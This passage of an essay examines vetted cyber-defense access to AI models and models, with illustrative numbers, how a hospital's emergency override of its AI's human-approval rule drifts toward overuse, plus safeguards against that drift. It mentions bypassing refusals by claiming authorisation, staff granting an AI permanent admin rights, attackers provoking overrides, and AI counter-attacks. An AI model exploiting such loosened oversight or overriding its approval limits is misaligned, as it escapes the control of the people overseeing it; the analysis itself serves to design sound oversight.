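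OpenAI's programme has followed a similar course. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April the company was shifting from restricting what its models can do to checking who uses them. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and individuals can apply if they have a hardware security key. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations, covers authorised attacks and includes specialised hacking models. OpenAI requires further approval for the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber. It has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

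Vetting deals with the problem that Campbell and colleagues identified, because an attacker must do more than type "I am authorized". It also makes an approved account more valuable to steal, which is a good reason to require hardware keys.

The published figures on use mostly concern benefits. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. To judge whether vetting has become lax, outsiders would need to know how many applicants each company rejected and how many approved users it caught misusing a model.

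The rapid widening looks more like a plan than like normalization. Anthropic wrote in April that it wanted people to use such models widely once it had better safeguards. In August it also announced a way to give defenders less than full access, in which security products would run Mythos 5 in the background and give customers only a result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting customers direct the model, which seems right.

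### What standing access leaves out

These programmes provide standing access rather than an emergency exception. The access is agreed in advance, like an airline's minimum equipment list, and neither starts nor ends with an emergency. A hospital could enrol before any attack and later investigate one with less risk of the refusals that Hugging Face's staff met, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter some.

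A hospital that waited until an attack to apply would be too late, because even Anthropic's fastest target is two days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a weekend. Defenders who are already enrolled can also lose access. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, which it restored to a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

Neither programme lifts either of the hospital's two restrictions. The programmes change what a model will help with, but the hospital decides which of its AI's actions need a person's approval, so it would still need its own override to suspend that rule. A counter-attack would remain forbidden, because Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data or devices in every tier, and OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have permission to test.

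### A model of growing use

Suppose the hospital creates an override that lifts the approval rule for an hour. The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. One unit of benefit or harm is one ward without its computers for an hour. If an activation goes badly wrong, the harm H is 1,000 units, or about forty wards for a day. Officers approve an activation when:

benefit > p × H

Here p is their estimate of the chance that an activation ends in disaster. They start at 1 in 20 and lower it to 1/(20 + n) after n harmless uses. Emergencies in which the override would save more than x units occur 200/x times a year, so small emergencies are more common than large ones.

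| Harmless uses so far | Estimated risk | Benefit needed | Uses per year | Expected yearly harm, by the officers' estimate | Expected yearly harm, if the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/20 | 50 | 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 1/40 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 400 |
| 60 | 1/80 | 12.5 | 16 | 200 | 800 |

Officers apply the same rule to every request but end up using the override four times as often. If they revise the estimate after each use, yearly use doubles about every three and a half years.

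By the hospital's own estimate, its yearly risk has not risen. Four uses with an expected harm of 50 units each come to 200 units a year, and so do sixteen uses at 12.5 each. A director who checked the total every year would see no change. But if the true risk per use has been 5 percent all along, expected harm has quadrupled to 800 units a year.

### When to lower the threshold

After 20 clean uses, the officers have halved their estimate. The evidence for doing so is fairly weak. At a true risk of 1 percent, the chance of 20 uses without a disaster is 82 percent, and at 5 percent it is 36 percent:

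0.99^20 / 0.95^20 ≈ 2.3

The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about 2.3 to 1. More than a third of hospitals with a true risk of 5 percent would get this far without a disaster. As with the shuttle's early flights, a short run of successes is consistent with a wide range of risks. After 60 clean uses the ratio is about 12 to 1, which is much stronger evidence.

Lowering the threshold can still be the right decision. Moving it from 50 to 12.5 adds twelve uses a year, which together save about 277 units. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the true risk:

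| True risk | Expected harm from twelve extra uses | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | Gain of about 157 |
| 5% | 600 | Loss of about 323 |

The possible loss is about twice the possible gain, so the change is worth making on average if the risk is at least twice as likely to be 1 percent as 5 percent. If officers began by thinking the two equally likely, their estimate would barely meet that condition after 20 clean uses and easily meet it after 60. A hospital that ignored its record would also be making a mistake.

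This reasoning assumes that the uses are alike and independent, that someone notices any disaster, and that the AI stays the same. It also assumes the hospital can average out disasters over the years, which would be wrong if the worst one could close the hospital.

### Rivals, unseen harm and new models

A rival's experience can be useful evidence. Suppose another hospital group reports 20 harmless uses of a similar override. Officers who add these to their own 20 would estimate the risk at 1 in 60, lower the threshold to about 17 and approve twelve uses a year. If the two groups keep pooling their records, each doubles its use in under two years. This increase is reasonable if the systems are alike and both groups report their disasters. If they report only their successes, officers will underestimate the risk.

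Competition can also push officers to use the override more often. If patients prefer the hospital that stays open during attacks, officers may add 20 units to the value of each activation because it helps their hospital compete. An activation worth 35 units then counts as 55 and passes a threshold of 50, although the override is no safer than before. The competitor clauses in AI companies' frameworks allow similar reasoning when they let a rival's conduct justify weaker protections.

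If some harm goes unseen, a clean record is very weak evidence that the override is safe. A counter-attack might disable a clinic in another country whose staff never learn the cause, or an intruder might quietly copy records while the approval rule is off. If people notice only one disaster in five, a true risk of 5 percent looks like 1 percent, and a true risk of 1 percent looks like 0.2 percent. Twenty apparently clean uses then favour the lower risk by only about 1.2 to 1, so officers who started with even odds between the two risks should not cut the threshold to 12.5.

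A new model, GPT-6 Cyber, might go wrong less often than earlier ones but do more damage when it does. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model in the same test set-up. OpenAI rated its hacking abilities Critical, up from High for the company's previous specialised model. The new model was also trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

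Suppose the hospital installs a new model that could do 2,000 units of harm, and the officers again estimate its risk at 1 in 20. The threshold should rise to 100, which allows two uses a year. If they carry over the old figures, they will set the threshold at 12.5 and approve sixteen uses a year. Expected harm would then be 1,600 units a year instead of 200.

Attackers can also learn where the threshold is. If officers lift the approval rule only for a major attack, an intruder who wants it lifted has to mount one, but at a threshold of 12.5 a minor attack is enough. The later activations may then be more dangerous than the early ones, because attackers provoked some of them to get the rule lifted.

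### Drift without a reckless decision

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process more generally. He pictured people at work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move people away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

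People rarely see how close they are to the safety boundary, because it depends partly on what others have done. In Rasmussen's example, the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in different parts of a shipping company had each made local decisions about loads, passenger numbers and schedules. Layers of protection can make the boundary even harder to see, because breaching one of several defences has no visible effect. Under cost pressure, the defences are therefore likely to decay together. The hospital's approval rule is one such defence. Lifting it does no harm while the network's other protections hold, and staff who see no harm may not check whether those protections still work.

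Unlike the people in Rasmussen's account, the officers in the hospital model drift without any pressure to save money or effort, because they learn from clean uses. Adding those pressures would speed up the drift, since a tired officer would rather approve one activation than read sixty requests. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he described in a simulation, which shows that his account is coherent. Evidence that real organisations behave this way has to come from cases such as NASA and the Navy.

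Rasmussen doubted both added safety margins and safety campaigns. People often adapt to a margin and use it up, and a campaign helps only while someone keeps pushing against the pressure of work. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. For the hospital, that would mean staging attacks on a copy of its network and measuring what the AI does with the approval rule lifted. Officers could run 60 trials in a month without risking a ward, though a staged attack may differ from a real one.

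*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, describes a "capability trap" that could also increase use of the override. An organisation under pressure can work harder or improve how it works. Cutting time for improvement raises output at once, but the damage to its capabilities appears later. By then the organisation is further behind and has even less time for improvement. The Navy's destroyers in Japan were in a similar position when missions displaced training.

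An override could create the same trap. The hospital could reduce its need for one by dividing its network so that few wards depend on any one server, or by cutting sixty approval requests to six clear ones. Both changes take months, while activating the override solves the immediate problem in a minute, so managers may keep postponing them. If neglect raises the number of occasions from 200/x to 300/x a year, a threshold of 12.5 produces 24 uses instead of 16. If the hospital makes the changes and halves the number of occasions to 100/x, it needs only eight uses, without refusing anyone.

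### The price of an override that is too hard to use

Too much caution also does harm. If the true risk is 1 percent, the right threshold is 10, but a nervous board might keep it at 50. The hospital would then turn down sixteen worthwhile activations a year. After subtracting the expected harm from those activations, it would lose about 162 units, equivalent to roughly forty wards going without computers for four hours.

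The hospital may never discover this mistake. An activation that goes wrong leads to an inquiry into the override, but when officers refuse to activate it and the wards lose their systems, people blame the attacker. Caution also prevents the hospital from gathering evidence. If officers had started with an estimate of 1 in 2, the threshold would have been 500, and at first they would have used the override about once every two and a half years, so they would have learned very slowly that it was safer than they thought.

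Staff who cannot use an exception may also work around the restriction, as Hugging Face's staff did. If a hospital's override took an hour to obtain, someone might give the AI permanent administrator rights after an attack. The register would then list few activations, even though the restriction no longer limited the AI in practice.

### Six safeguards and the emergencies they could block

Automatic expiry limits the harm from each use but not the number of uses. If ending every activation after an hour cuts the possible harm from 1,000 units to 500, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 and yearly use rises from four to eight. This is a good trade, because expected harm stays the same and the hospital gets help in more emergencies. To limit drift, the lowered threshold should expire too. If it returned to 50 each January unless officers made a new case for lowering it, yearly use would stay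 between four and five. If an attack lasted longer than an hour, the approval rule would return in the middle of it, and an attacker who knew the limit could wait for that. One extension, granted by a second person, would cover most such cases.

A cap on activations limits expected harm even when everyone's risk estimate is wrong. If the true risk is 5 percent, a limit of six activations a year keeps expected harm to at most 300 units, compared with 800 for sixteen. But at sixteen requests a year, the hospital would reach its limit by the middle of May, perhaps on minor attacks, and have no activations left for a major attack in June. An attacker could also use up the allowance deliberately. Having the sixth activation trigger an outside review would be safer than blocking the seventh.

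Anthropic's seat limits show how a cap on users can fail. According to Anthropic, an organisation that exceeds its limit for Red Team or Specialized Access in the developer console loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, and every administrator counts as a seat. A company already at its limit could therefore cut off its own defenders by adding an administrator during an attack.

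An independent decision-maker can keep the estimate at 1 in 20 until there is good evidence for a lower one, and should be harder to persuade that a rival's conduct makes an activation worth more. But waiting for approval causes delay. If the delay uses up 40 percent of the benefit, an occasion must be worth 83 units at the outset to deliver 50, and such occasions come up only 2.4 times a year instead of four. The decision-maker may also refuse too readily, since people will blame them more for a disastrous activation than for a refusal. The Navy's technical authority usually had days to think, but the hospital would need someone on call at all hours who promises to respond within a few minutes.

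Requiring follow-up work from the department that requests an activation sets a minimum for the threshold. Suppose each activation requires 25 units of work from that department, such as a written account and a review the next day. After 60 harmless uses, an activation must save 37.5 units instead of 12.5, so officers use the override about five times a year instead of sixteen. Even if they came to believe it was perfectly safe, they would use it no more than eight times a year. At the start, however, the added work raises the threshold from 50 to 75 and discourages some worthwhile uses. If the work feels like a punishment, an officer may hesitate in a real emergency. The work should therefore come afterwards, and nobody should suffer for a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

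Requiring a new safety case for each model would stop the hospital from relying on an old model's record to judge a new one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos in about seven months, so a hospital that used its override four times a year would average less than one use per version. That is too little experience to justify a lower threshold, so the evidence would have to come from tests and staged attacks.

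Each of Anthropic's access tiers covers "new models moving forward", while OpenAI decides access model by model. For example, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's approach is closer to requiring a fresh safety case for each model, but it leaves many defenders facing more refusals on the latest model while attackers use whatever they can get. A hospital could reduce this disadvantage by keeping the old model, with its approved override, until the new one has passed its own safety case.

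Publishing the counts would let outsiders see use rising from four to eight to sixteen and ask why, though it would not change any single decision. It would also give hospitals far more evidence about the risk. Fifty hospitals with the same AI and four activations each would record 200 uses in a year. They should expect about two disasters if the risk per use is 1 percent and about ten if it is 5 percent, which is enough to tell the two apart. However, a hospital that fears headlines may avoid using its override, and prompt, detailed reports would help attackers learn what triggers it. A regulator could instead publish combined figures after a delay, and include refused requests and emergencies in which nobody requested the override.

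The hospital does not have to apply all six to everything the AI might do. If the AI cut off the hospital's own servers, staff would notice the harm quickly and could usually reverse it. A duty officer could reasonably lift the approval rule for that action alone, for ten minutes, while the person on call joins and decides whether to extend the exception to an hour. As the record grows, the hospital could make this exception easier to use.

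The hospital should keep its ban on counter-attacks even in an emergency, because a long record without complaints would be poor evidence that the counter-attacks were harmless.
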